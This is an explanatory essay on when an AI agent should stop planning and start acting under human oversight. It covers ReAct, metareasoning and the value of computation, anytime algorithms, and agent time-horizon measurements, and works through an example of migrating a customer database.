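# When an AI agent should stop planning and start acting under human oversight

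## What does an agent decide when it stops planning and starts acting?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. It receives the result of each action as new information. Most agents today combine a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives, with ordinary software that passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results. When a person asks how to move a database, an agent may move it rather than only give advice, as a chatbot would.

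An agent's plan is a stated course of future actions, in full or in outline, that guides what it does next. Execution means carrying out those actions. If the plan turns out not to fit during execution, the agent can make a new one (replanning) or change only the part that failed (plan repair). Oversight is the work people do to keep an agent acting as they want, which includes reading its plans, watching its actions, correcting it and, if necessary, stopping it. People often exercise oversight through consent, approving either a whole plan before the agent carries it out or a single action just before it runs. These differ considerably because approving a plan means consenting to actions whose circumstances nobody has seen yet.

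### Thinking, acting and asking

When an agent moves from planning to acting, it makes at least three decisions: whether to think more, whether to act, and whether to ask a person.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the difference between thinking and acting. It writes A for the set of actions an agent can take in its environment and L for the set of all pieces of language. At each step the agent picks something from the combined set, Â = A ∪ L. When it picks an action from A, such as a search query, the environment returns an observation. A member of L, which the paper calls a thought, changes nothing outside the agent and produces no observation. The thought is only added to the context, the running record of what the agent has seen and done, so the context c at time t becomes c(t+1) = (c(t), thought). Thinking can therefore draw out what is already in the record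 or in the model's training, but it cannot supply a fact that is in neither.

Asking a person resembles the actions in A in that the agent sends a message and gets a reply. It differs in that it takes up somebody's attention and the reply can give permission, which no thought or tool supplies. An agent may have excellent grounds for thinking that a folder is useless and still need permission to delete it.

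Suppose an agent tidying customer records finds two with the same email address but different surnames. By thinking further, it may guess that both belong to one customer who changed surname after marrying. Querying the order history may show that the records also share a delivery address, which is stronger evidence than a guess. Whether to merge such records depends on the company's policy, and if nobody has written that policy down, an employee has to decide. An agent that checks only whether it is certain enough to go on will handle such cases badly, because it will reason at length about something one query would settle or interrupt a person over something it could have looked up.

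Designers often have an agent stop planning, ask for consent and start acting all at the same moment. The agent writes a plan, a person clicks a button, and execution starts. This may be sensible, but the three decisions can be made separately. An agent can take harmless steps before asking anyone anything, ask a question in the middle of planning, or pause for human review long after execution has begun.

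Thinking also takes time. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent that spends ten minutes working out what would have been the best thing to do ten minutes ago. Because the world changes while the agent reasons, a fair answer now can be more useful than a better one later. The textbook adds that the agent usually does not know how much a little more reasoning would improve its choice, and trying to find out leaves less time for reasoning about the task. The theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason, gives a formal rule for stopping when more thought would no longer improve the choice enough to justify the delay.

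### What a plan is for

The most obvious use of a plan is to help an agent choose better actions. By working out consequences in advance, the agent can discover that a convenient early step rules out a necessary later one. For example, if every order in a new database must refer to an existing customer, copying the orders before the customers will fail. Noticing this while planning takes a moment and may save an afternoon during execution.

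A plan also keeps a long task coherent. After a few hundred actions, the reason for any one of them lies far back in the record, but a written plan keeps what the agent has done, what remains and why in one place. Yao and colleagues show the problem on a small scale in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. An agent prompted to act without writing any thoughts failed to recognise from its own record that a certain sink did not contain the pepper shaker, and it kept issuing actions that made no sense. Longer tasks require an agent to keep track of more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of AI test results from the research organisation METR, describes the typical multi-hour task as something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

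The remaining use of a plan is to let a person inspect what the agent intends to do before it acts. An objection at that point takes one sentence, while the same objection after thirty actions may mean undoing all thirty. Yao and colleagues count this kind of inspection among the merits of written thoughts, since people can read them to see the basis of an action and edit one to redirect the agent mid-task. The benefit depends on the agent following its plan and on the reader spotting what is wrong with it, and neither is guaranteed.

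Planning can help an agent choose its next action, keep it on course through a long job, or help a person supervise it, but a plan that serves one of these uses may not serve the others. A chess program looks many moves ahead, plays one move, and searches again after the reply. The lookahead improves its choice, and the program then discards it without anyone needing to read it. An agent's working notes for a long job may run to hundreds of lines, too many for a supervisor who has two minutes, while a short plan that suits the supervisor may leave out most of what the agent needs. Showing that more planning improves an agent's choices therefore doesn't show that it will help anyone supervise the agent.

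### Planning everything first, or reacting step by step

At one extreme, an agent starts acting only after its search for a plan has succeeded. Early planning programs were close to this extreme. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot called Shakey. STRIPS described each action by the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts the action makes true or false. Given descriptions of the starting state and the goal, it searched for a sequence of actions that led from one to the other.

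The approach makes three strong assumptions: the planner knows the starting state, every action has a certain effect, and nothing else changes the world in the meantime. The planner can then compute the state that follows any sequence of actions, so the agent doesn't need to observe the world as it acts. When effects are uncertain, the possible executions branch, and the planner needs an answer for every branch. Even without uncertainty, planning is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the world. Forty yes-or-no facts allow more than a trillion combinations. The first assumption fails for a real customer database, because nobody knows what staff have typed into the "notes" field over fifteen years without reading it.

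At the opposite extreme, an agent has no plan and picks each action from what it has observed so far. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is near this end. The language model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. For tasks with many actions, they let it decide when to write one, so thoughts were only occasional. A thought may contain a plan, but ReAct doesn't require the model to finish the plan before it starts acting.

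Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, which interleaves thoughts and actions, on PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google language model, with a few worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, against 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone, without looking anything up. On Fever, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, acting alone 58.9% and reasoning alone 56.3%. ReAct therefore beat acting alone on both tests, but beat reasoning alone only on Fever, where small differences of fact decide the answer. A sample of HotpotQA transcripts that the team labelled by hand suggests why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, against 16% for reasoning alone,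 and these included loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

The best scores came from switching between reasoning alone and consulting Wikipedia. In one version, the model reasoned through a question several times and turned to Wikipedia if its most common answer came up in less than half of the attempts. This version scored 64.6% on Fever. In the other, the model started with Wikipedia and fell back on reasoning alone if it had no answer after a fixed number of steps, which scored 35.1% on HotpotQA. Both are crude rules for choosing between thinking and acting, but disagreement among repeated attempts is a reasonable sign that the model lacks a fact and won't find it by thinking more.

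It is unclear how much of this is due to the thinking. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that varied the worked examples in the prompt. On tasks such as ALFWorld, performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, and neither the content of the thoughts nor their interleaving with actions explained it. Even replacing words with synonyms affected performance. This is a serious objection to the 2022 explanation, at least for models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The early scores are weak evidence that stopping to think improves the next action. The objection applies less to ReAct as a way of connecting a model to its tools, and in 2026 METR still listed ReAct among the set-ups in which it tests new models.

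### How long a task agents now complete

This question has become more pressing because agents can now take on much longer tasks. METR usually measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent should complete successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures difficulty, not running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A person can wait for a one-hour task to finish and then check the result, but a 27-hour task involves many decisions, and an early mistake may have most of a day's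 work built on it before anyone looks.

The growth in AI time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however the method varied, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

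Estimates based on ordinary work are also lower than those based on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That would put the even-odds length for this kind of work at a few hours, not a day, though an unsupervised agent can still do a lot of damage to a database in that time. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times what OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times what Google's imply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

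### An agent moves a database

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists updating customer records among the tedious jobs the model can take over. A larger job of the same kind will serve as an example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

An agent must move a company's customer records to a new database in 40 steps. It copies the records in batches, converts dates and telephone numbers to the new format, reconnects the programs that use them, and in the last step deletes the old copy. Each step has a 2% chance of an error that nobody notices at the time, such as swapping the day and month in a batch. A review takes a person 60 seconds, and redoing a step takes 30 seconds. The deletion is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense. The agent can undo every other step.

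A single step goes right with probability 0.98. If errors strike each step independently, two steps both go right with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and all forty with probability 0.98 to the 40th power, which is about 0.45. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. An agent that is right 98% of the time at every step will more often than not reach the end with something wrong in the data. Independence is a simplification, since an agent that misreads a date format in one batch will probably misread it in the next. With the same 2% per step, errors that cluster in this way leave more runs spotless and make the bad runs worse.

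## When is more thinking worth its cost?

An agent that makes at least one error in 55% of its database moves should think hardest before it deletes the old copy, because thinking harder before most other steps would waste time. Suppose somebody notices a bad step at once and the agent redoes it in 30 seconds. With a 2% chance of error, the agent loses an average of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 seconds per step, so even a perfect check isn't worth a full second. But the agent takes 39 steps before it deletes the old copy, and the chance that at least one of them went wrong is about 54.5%. If an error takes eight hours to repair after the deletion, finding and fixing every error beforehand saves more than four hours on average, which would justify spending an hour comparing the two databases.

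Both calculations compare the expected benefit of more reasoning with its cost. The stopping rule in metareasoning theory is based on the same comparison. The rule is easy to state but hard to apply exactly.

### From the value of information to the value of computation

The theory began with the value of learning facts. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how much a person should pay to learn something before making a choice. The value of information is how much learning it first is expected to improve the choice.

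Suppose an agent can transfer customer records by two routes. Route A, the old system's export tool, is worth 10 units of benefit to the company. Route B, a direct connection, is worth 18 if it keeps the order history intact and 0 if it doesn't, with equal odds. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that knows no more than this should choose A. Now suppose a trial run would reveal what B is worth. The agent would then choose B if it is worth 18 and A otherwise, for an average of (18 + 10) / 2 = 14. That is a gain of 4, so the agent should run the trial if doing so would use up 2 units of benefit, but not if it would use up 5.

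All of the gain comes from cases where the agent changes its choice. If B were worth either 0 or 9, the trial would settle just as much uncertainty but would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A whatever the result.

An agent can also be uncertain about things it could work out from information it already has. Sezener's master's thesis, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), gives the example of a tennis robot preparing its next shot. The robot can take more readings of the ball's speed and position, or it can spend processor time projecting the ball's path from the readings it has. Either might change the shot, and the same calculation gives the value of each. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice from more reasoning, minus the cost of that reasoning.

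*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of valuing computation as one values information to work by Matheson in 1968. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the idea as a way to control a chess program's search. Good also distinguished two standards of rationality. Under Type I, the usual standard, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, ignoring deliberation costs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his definition of Type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

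*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a computer advising on a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, delay may lead to cardiac arrest. If she has only mild distress, a ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. The computer has to calculate that probability from a large network of medical knowledge, and it can keep narrowing its estimate the longer it runs, but running longer also delays her treatment.

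If the threshold for recommending a ventilator is 30% and the computer has narrowed the probability to between 60% and 80%, a more exact figure can't change the advice, so the computer should recommend the ventilator now. If the range is 20% to 45%, a few more seconds of computation may be worthwhile. Under Horvitz and colleagues' rule, the system should stop reflecting and act when no amount of further computation would bring a net benefit.

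### The rule in symbols

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its standard form between 1988 and 1991, and used it to control search in the board game Othello. Their definition, which Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, also use, comes to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a, B)] − maxₐ U(a, b) − E[K]

Here b is the agent's current belief and c is the computation it is considering. U(a, b) is the value the agent expects from action a given belief b, and maxₐ gives the value for the best action. B is the belief the agent will have when it stops thinking, if it runs c and then continues in the best possible way. K is the total cost of all the computations it has run by then. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

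No further test is available after the trial run of Route B, so B in the formula is the belief after the trial. At a cost of 2, the value of computation is 14 − 10 − 2 = 2, and at a cost of 5, it is 14 − 10 − 5 = −1. Under the rule, the agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts as soon as no available computation has a positive value. The formula doesn't specify whose costs K includes, which matters when the agent saves its own time at somebody else's expense.

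Hay and colleagues turn this rule into a formal decision problem called a metalevel decision process. Its state is the list of results the agent's computations have produced so far, which starts empty. At each turn, the agent chooses between running an available computation, which adds one result to the list and lowers its score by a fixed amount k, and ending deliberation, a move written ⊥. When it stops, it takes whichever action looks best given the list. If it has run N computations, its score is that action's expected worth minus kN. The best policy for thinking is the one with the highest average score.

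Hay and colleagues prove that, in this set-up, the best policy runs on average no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by k, the cost of each computation. The value of perfect information is the gain from learning everything at no cost. In the two-route example, that value is 4, so if each computation costs 2, the best policy runs at most two on average, however many are available.

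Even an agent that follows the best possible rule for when to stop thinking will occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. Suppose it must choose between an even bet and a bet on a coin that lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate tosses with little computation, and only the difference between the number of heads and tails tells it anything about the coin. Whenever the two are equal, the agent knows exactly as much as it did at the start, so if tossing was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, regardless of how much computation the agent has already used. Long simulations are exponentially rare, but their length has no upper limit.

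### The error of looking one computation ahead

The definition assumes that the agent will continue optimally after c, but finding the best continuation may require considering every sequence of computations. One shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. The agent estimates how much c would improve the choice it would make immediately afterward, subtracts the cost of c alone, and stops thinking if no single computation has a positive net value.

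Valuing tests one at a time can go badly wrong. Suppose Route A is still worth 10, but B's worth is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. One part might depend on the order history and the other on the customers' payment details. B is worth 6 on average, so A is ahead. If the agent tests one part and finds a 6, B's expected worth rises to 6 + 3 = 9, still below 10. If it finds a 0, B's expected worth falls to 3. Neither result changes the choice, so each test on its own is worth nothing, and an agent that values tests one at a time takes A without running either.

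Yet both parts come out at 6 a quarter of the time, and B is then worth 12, which is 2 more than A. Learning both therefore gains 2 × ¼ = 0.5 on average. The agent can skip the second test if the first shows a 0, so it runs 1.5 tests on average. If each test subtracts 0.1 from its result, it loses 0.15 on average to gain 0.5. Once the first test has shown a 6, the second has an even chance of revealing an improvement of 2, so it is worth 1 before the 0.1 is subtracted. The one-step agent misses this gain because it never runs the first test.

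Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best policy also computes. An agent that applies the rule exactly may therefore stop too early, but it never thinks too long. For some problems, the two policies are also close enough to set a firm limit on how much the best policy computes. If one option succeeds half the time, nothing is known about the other's success rate, and each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.01 of the value of a success, the best policy runs at most 22 simulations.

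How much the error matters depends on how the benefit of each further computation changes. Callaway and colleagues point out that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the choice by less than the one before, but fails when it takes several computations to change the choice. In their example, an emergency manager uses slow simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people where they are, while two or three might.

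Callaway and colleagues measured the loss on a simple prediction task. An agent had to guess which of two things would happen, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Before guessing, it could gather up to 29 pieces of unreliable evidence, each of which reduced its score. The benefit of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, so they had a program learn from experience how to weight the two. Across the range of deductions at which gathering more than one piece of evidence was worthwhile, the learned policy scored 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule, and it was never more than 5.19% below the optimum. The one-step value alone predicted the true value of thinking when the deduction was large, but the value of perfect information counted for more when the deduction was very small. This fits the two-part example, since the one-step rule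 misses more worthwhile sequences of tests when each test uses fewer resources.

### Deciding whether to think is itself thinking

To apply any of these rules, an agent must estimate what a computation is worth, and making that estimate also takes computation. It seems the agent should first ask whether the estimate is worth making, and before that, whether this question is worth asking. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Picking an amount takes deliberation, so a fuller description of the problem includes the ways the person could deliberate. A still fuller one includes the ways of choosing how to deliberate, and there is no obvious place to stop.

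*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the objection formally. A perfectly rational agent looks for the policy π with the highest utility, U(π). If that search is too hard, metareasoning replaces it with a search for the policy with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But this search covers the same policies and adds a term to calculate, and the paper concludes that the approach, carried to its logical end, leads to an infinite regress.

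An agent can budget time for metareasoning. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) work out how to divide time between metareasoning and carrying out a solution, since time spent on the first is no longer available for the second. This is useful when someone can calculate the division in advance or with little computation. Otherwise, the budget must also include the time spent calculating it.

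Russell and Subramanian give a more radical answer, called bounded optimality, which judges the agent's whole program rather than its deliberation before each decision. The best program is the one that, among all those the agent's hardware can run, performs best across the situations the agent will meet. That program may contain a crude stopping rule, which the agent doesn't have to justify each time it uses it. Training a language model with a reward that subtracts a penalty for reasoning is roughly a search for such a program. The agent escapes the regress because the designer has taken over the problem of when to stop thinking, but the designer then needs a fair idea of what the agent will face. For example, a program tuned on tidy databases may stop checking much too soon on an untidy one.

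Thorstad's own reply is that how to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating are separate questions, each with its own answer, and nobody has to solve them all at once. The right answer at a high level may be to do nothing, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable. Thorstad contrasts this with attempts to prove that the whole series of problems settles on a single solution. One such proof applies only to an agent that hardly deliberates, because its way of deliberating must lead to the same action whatever the state of the world.

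A rough estimate of whether to keep thinking can still be useful, even though the regress means no agent can show, at every level, that it has thought for exactly the right time. Sezener compares the situation with training a neural network. Newton's method calculates the best step at each point, which takes a lot of computation, while stochastic gradient descent takes rough, quick steps and often makes more progress with the same amount of computation. Similarly, doing some metareasoning can work better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly. The estimate needs to take much less time than the thinking it governs. An agent can reasonably spend a second deciding whether to plan for ten minutes, but not deciding whether to have a thought that takes half a second.

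### How hard the exact answer is

Even without the regress, finding the best way to allocate thinking is often harder than the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that three tasks most metareasoning systems would have to handle are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the problem's size.

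In the simplest task, an agent must divide its time among several problems, and it knows exactly how much each will benefit from any amount of thought. Conitzer and Sandholm's example is a newspaper company planning delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, by working on two of the cities. With six hours it can save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city. Because one more hour can change the whole schedule, a program can't simply build up a good allocation an hour at a time. The task is NP-hard even though the agent knows every benefit in advance.

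Choosing which tests to run is harder when their results are uncertain. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper, and has time for only some of its tests. The best plan is to test for silver first, and then for gold if there is silver or for copper if there isn't, so the second test depends on the result of the first. Conitzer and Sandholm show that choosing even the first test is NP-hard in general, even if each option has at most one test with two possible results. When the agent must pick tests to find out what state the world is in, the problem can be PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

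These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and they depend on irregular returns. If each hour of thought on a problem gains less than the hour before, the allocation task becomes easy. The one-step rule also works under this condition. Conitzer and Sandholm caution that real algorithms often fail to meet it, because many have a set-up phase in which nothing improves, and some improve again after a plateau when they switch methods.

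Another way around the difficulty is to reason about thinking in larger pieces. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which a player sees a map of hidden rewards, pays a fee to click on and uncover each one, and may stop at any time and choose a path. Each click stands for one piece of planning. Earlier programs that searched for good clicking strategies considered every possible click at every turn, so their running time grew exponentially with the size of the map. Consul and colleagues split the problem into choosing a destination by its value and then planning how to get there, which greatly reduced the computing needed without making the strategies worse. People who learned the strategies did better in tasks that required planning up to eight steps ahead, which none of the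 earlier approaches had achieved. However, the split requires a small set of sensible destinations to choose from, which a task with an unclear goal doesn't have.

### When the first action leads to further choices

So far the agent has thought, acted once and finished. In a real plan, it can think again after the first action, which changes what that action is worth.

Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, explain this with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money drawn from the same distribution. A person picks a room, opens one box and keeps the money. If they must choose the box blind, the rooms are equally good. If they can look inside all the boxes after entering, the room with five is better, because the best of five boxes tends to hold more than the best of two. For example, if each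 box is equally likely to hold nothing or $100, a blind choice is worth $50 on average in either room. Looking first raises the average to $75 in the small room and about $97 in the large one.

Sezener and Dayan distinguish between an action's static value, which is its value if the agent does no further thinking, and its dynamic value, which is its value if the agent will later resolve all its uncertainty. An agent that will do a limited amount of further thinking should expect a value between the two. So the value of moving to a position depends on how much the agent will think once it gets there. Sezener describes a chess player who is short of time and avoids a complicated, possibly excellent move because there won't be time to work through what follows.

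Because the database agent can think again later, it has reason to favour early steps that leave several ways to continue. If it copies a batch and keeps the original, it can examine the result and then choose between converting it, trying another format and starting again. It has fewer options if it moves the batch and discards the original. An estimate that ignores later thinking rates the two steps the same if they work equally well on average.

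In a thesis, Sezener turned these values into a search method for choosing moves and tested it on artificial decision trees and peg solitaire, a one-player board game. With the same number of simulations, the method beat the alternatives or roughly matched the best of them. Sezener calls it a partial remedy because someone has to choose in advance how many actions ahead to calculate. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and is uncertain only because it hasn't finished calculating.

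### Thinking while the world moves

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) tested how well an approximate rule works when an agent must switch between thinking and acting. They treat thinking as one of the agent's actions, so at each step it either thinks or does what its current plan recommends. Thinking uses resources, and the world may change in the meantime. A drone uses power to hover while it thinks, and a Mars rover that thinks for too long may still be in the open when a sandstorm arrives. The value of computation is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent acts now, minus the expected cost if it thinks first.

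Lin and colleagues prove that solving this problem exactly is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. But their construction runs the planner to the end to find out how its planning would progress, which is too late to help the agent decide when to stop. They therefore estimate the benefit of more thinking as if the agent will think for only one more round, and repeat the estimate at every step so the agent can still choose to think more later.

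The estimate relies on a planner that keeps, for each action, an upper bound on the expected cost of reaching the goal, and lowers these bounds as it works. The agent records how far each bound dropped in the last round of planning and assumes the next drop will be between zero and that amount. It then uses this range to calculate how likely another round is to change the recommended action and how much that change would reduce the expected cost.

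The tests took place on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with winds that pushed the agent. The table shows the average cost of reaching the goal under the crude policy the agent started with, and under the best policy if thinking added no cost. The difference is the most that metareasoning could gain at the start.

| World | What happens when the agent thinks | Starting policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
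| Stochastic, varying the price of thinking | It stays put and pays | 1,089 | 103.9 |
| Stochastic, varying the price of acting | It stays put and pays | 767.3 | 68.1 |
| Traps | It stays put and pays 100 at the start, 10 elsewhere | 979 | 113.5 |
| DynamicNOP-1 | It pays 1 and the wind moves it, usually away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 |
| DynamicNOP-2 | As above, but a wind along the top row offers a way back | 119.4 | 66 |

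Lin and colleagues compared their method with simpler rules, such as thinking for a fixed number of rounds and then only acting, or thinking at each step with a fixed probability. They ran each rule 1,000 times. In the Stochastic world, their method beat the best of the simpler rules at every penalty for thinking, even though the simpler rules' settings were chosen in hindsight. In Traps, planning everything at the start did very poorly because the penalty for thinking was highest there. With the new method, the agent thought once at the start, moved somewhere with a lower penalty and thought again.

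The new method did much less well in DynamicNOP-1, where it was nearly optimal to think for one to three rounds at the start and then move. The method often did something similar, but sometimes the wind carried the agent to a square it had never seen. The agent had no record of how its bounds had changed there, so it had to think again, and it drifted further while thinking. A few such runs worsened the average result. The method performed much better in DynamicNOP-2, where an agent that had drifted could still recover. An agent that is poor at judging when to stop thinking therefore does the most harm where the effects of delay are hard to reverse.

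The one-step assumption makes an agent stop too early. Looking several rounds ahead is the natural remedy, but Lin and colleagues got worse results when they tried it, because each prediction depended on earlier ones and the errors accumulated. The two-part example shows what a longer view can gain when the agent knows the odds exactly. When the agent has only rough estimates, looking one step ahead may be safer, even though it tends to stop the agent too early.

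These were artificial worlds, and the planner supplied a bound on how much its plan could still improve. An agent moving customer records has no such bound, so it would have to estimate the value of another minute's planning in some other way, such as from a record of how much extra planning time has improved its past plans.

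## How long should an agent improve a plan before using it?

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that returns a usable answer whenever the agent stops it, and usually a better one the longer it runs. Its performance profile records how answer quality rises with computing time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced both terms in the late 1980s. Eric Horvitz developed a model called flexible computation, which Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) describe in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* as essentially identical. Both models respond to a problem Herbert Simon posed in 1958, which was to find the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". An anytime algorithm doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the agent still has to decide when to stop it.

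### A courier with two things to plan

In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) described a robot that delivers parcels in Manhattan. It has to choose the order of its stops and find a path from each stop to the next. The faster it finishes, the more deliveries it can make, so it shouldn't spend ten minutes on planning that saves only five minutes of delivery time. They simulated the city as a grid with a fifth of its squares blocked and measured how much each kind of planning helped.

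The robot starts with any order of stops and looks for pairs of legs it can exchange to shorten the tour. If it runs this procedure to the end, the tour is on average within 2% of the shortest possible. The first exchanges tend to save more distance than later ones.

Path planning has a different profile. The program builds a path square by square from the starting point. If the robot interrupts it, the robot gets the first part of a path, which is still useful because it can feel its way around obstacles for the rest of the journey. Feeling its way takes about three times as long as following a planned path, so each planned square saves the time of walking two squares, until the path is complete. Because each square saves the same amount of time, a robot standing still has no reason to stop planning halfway. If planning a square takes less time than walking two, it should plan the whole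 path. Otherwise, it should set off at once.

### Where the gain equals the cost of delay

When returns diminish, the best stopping time usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose a plan has quality Q(t) after t minutes of planning, and each minute of delay costs c units of quality. The agent wants the largest value of

Q(t) − ct.

The agent should keep planning only while the gain from another moment of planning exceeds the loss. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, so Q′(t) = c, where Q′(t) is the rate at which the plan's quality is rising and c is the loss per unit of planning time.

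Suppose the agent that moves customer records produces plans of quality 100(1 − e^(−t/5)). Quality starts at 0 and approaches 100, and the remaining shortfall shrinks by about 63% every five minutes. Its rate of improvement is 20e^(−t/5), so the best stopping time is

t = 5 ln(20/c).

If each minute of delay loses 4 units of value, the agent should stop planning after about 8 minutes, with a plan of quality 80. If each minute loses 8 units, it should stop after about 4.6 minutes, with a plan of quality 60. At a loss of 20 or more units a minute, it shouldn't plan at all, because even the first moment of planning gains no more than the delay loses.

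Stopping slightly too early or too late makes little difference. If each minute of delay subtracts 4 from a plan's value, stopping at the best time leaves a net value of 47.8. Stopping two minutes early leaves 45.9, and stopping two minutes late leaves 46.5, but planning for 20 minutes leaves only 18.2. A rough stopping rule therefore gets most of the benefit if it prevents very long delays. Farquhar (2004), in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, found something similar in experiments on sliding-tile puzzles and grid routes. The largest improvements came from better ways of using search results to choose an action, while better rules for directing and stopping the search gave smaller ones.

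*Computational Limits* points out that, in practice, a plan's quality typically improves in jumps, whenever the agent finds a better solution than its current one. The penalty for waiting also rarely grows at a steady rate, since it often depends on deadlines the agent may not know.

### Looking at the plan while it improves

Jumps matter because a smooth performance profile may be an average of runs that are not smooth. Suppose that in each run, the database planner's plan has quality 0 until the planner finds the right order for the steps, when quality jumps to 100. If the planner is equally likely to find the order in the next minute however long it has already been searching, and takes five minutes on average, then the average quality over many runs after t minutes is 100(1 − e^(−t/5)), the same curve as before.

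An agent that knows only the curve will stop at 8 minutes, for an average net value of 47.8. Some of its runs will have succeeded in the first minute and gained nothing from the next seven, and a fifth will end without a working plan. If the agent can see whether the planner has succeeded, it should stop as soon as that happens. Every run then ends with quality 100 after an average of five minutes, for an average net value of 100 − 20 = 80.

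Hansen and Zilberstein call the first approach fixed allocation and the second monitoring. Fixed allocation works well if there is little uncertainty about how fast the plan will improve or how urgent it will become. For monitoring, the agent needs a more detailed profile, which gives the probability of reaching each quality level after a further period of planning, starting from the quality it has now. Hansen and Zilberstein then calculate the best rule by working backward from the last moment at which the agent could stop:

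V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }

V(q, t) is the larger of two terms. The first, U(q, t), is the value of stopping at time t with a plan of quality q, minus the penalty for delay. The second is the average value of planning for one more step of length Δt and then deciding again, where q′ is the quality the plan may have by then. The agent has to stop at the final step, so the value there is easy to calculate, and each earlier step uses the values already calculated for the next one. The resulting table shows whether the agent should continue at every combination of quality and time. With 10 quality levels and 60 time steps, filling it in takes around 6,000 small calculations, which a designer can do before the agent starts work.

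The table avoids the one-step rule's tendency to stop too early. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the one-step rule does just as well as the table when planning has diminishing returns, estimating the next gain takes negligible time, and each further minute of delay reduces the plan's value by at least as much as the one before.

Checking a plan may take time, so Hansen and Zilberstein extend the calculation to choose when to check next as well as when to stop. In the database example, if each check subtracts 1 unit of value, the agent does best to check about every minute and a half, for a net value of about 73. If each check subtracts 10 units, it should check about every four minutes, and its net value falls to about 53, only slightly more than the 47.8 it would get by stopping at 8 minutes without checking.

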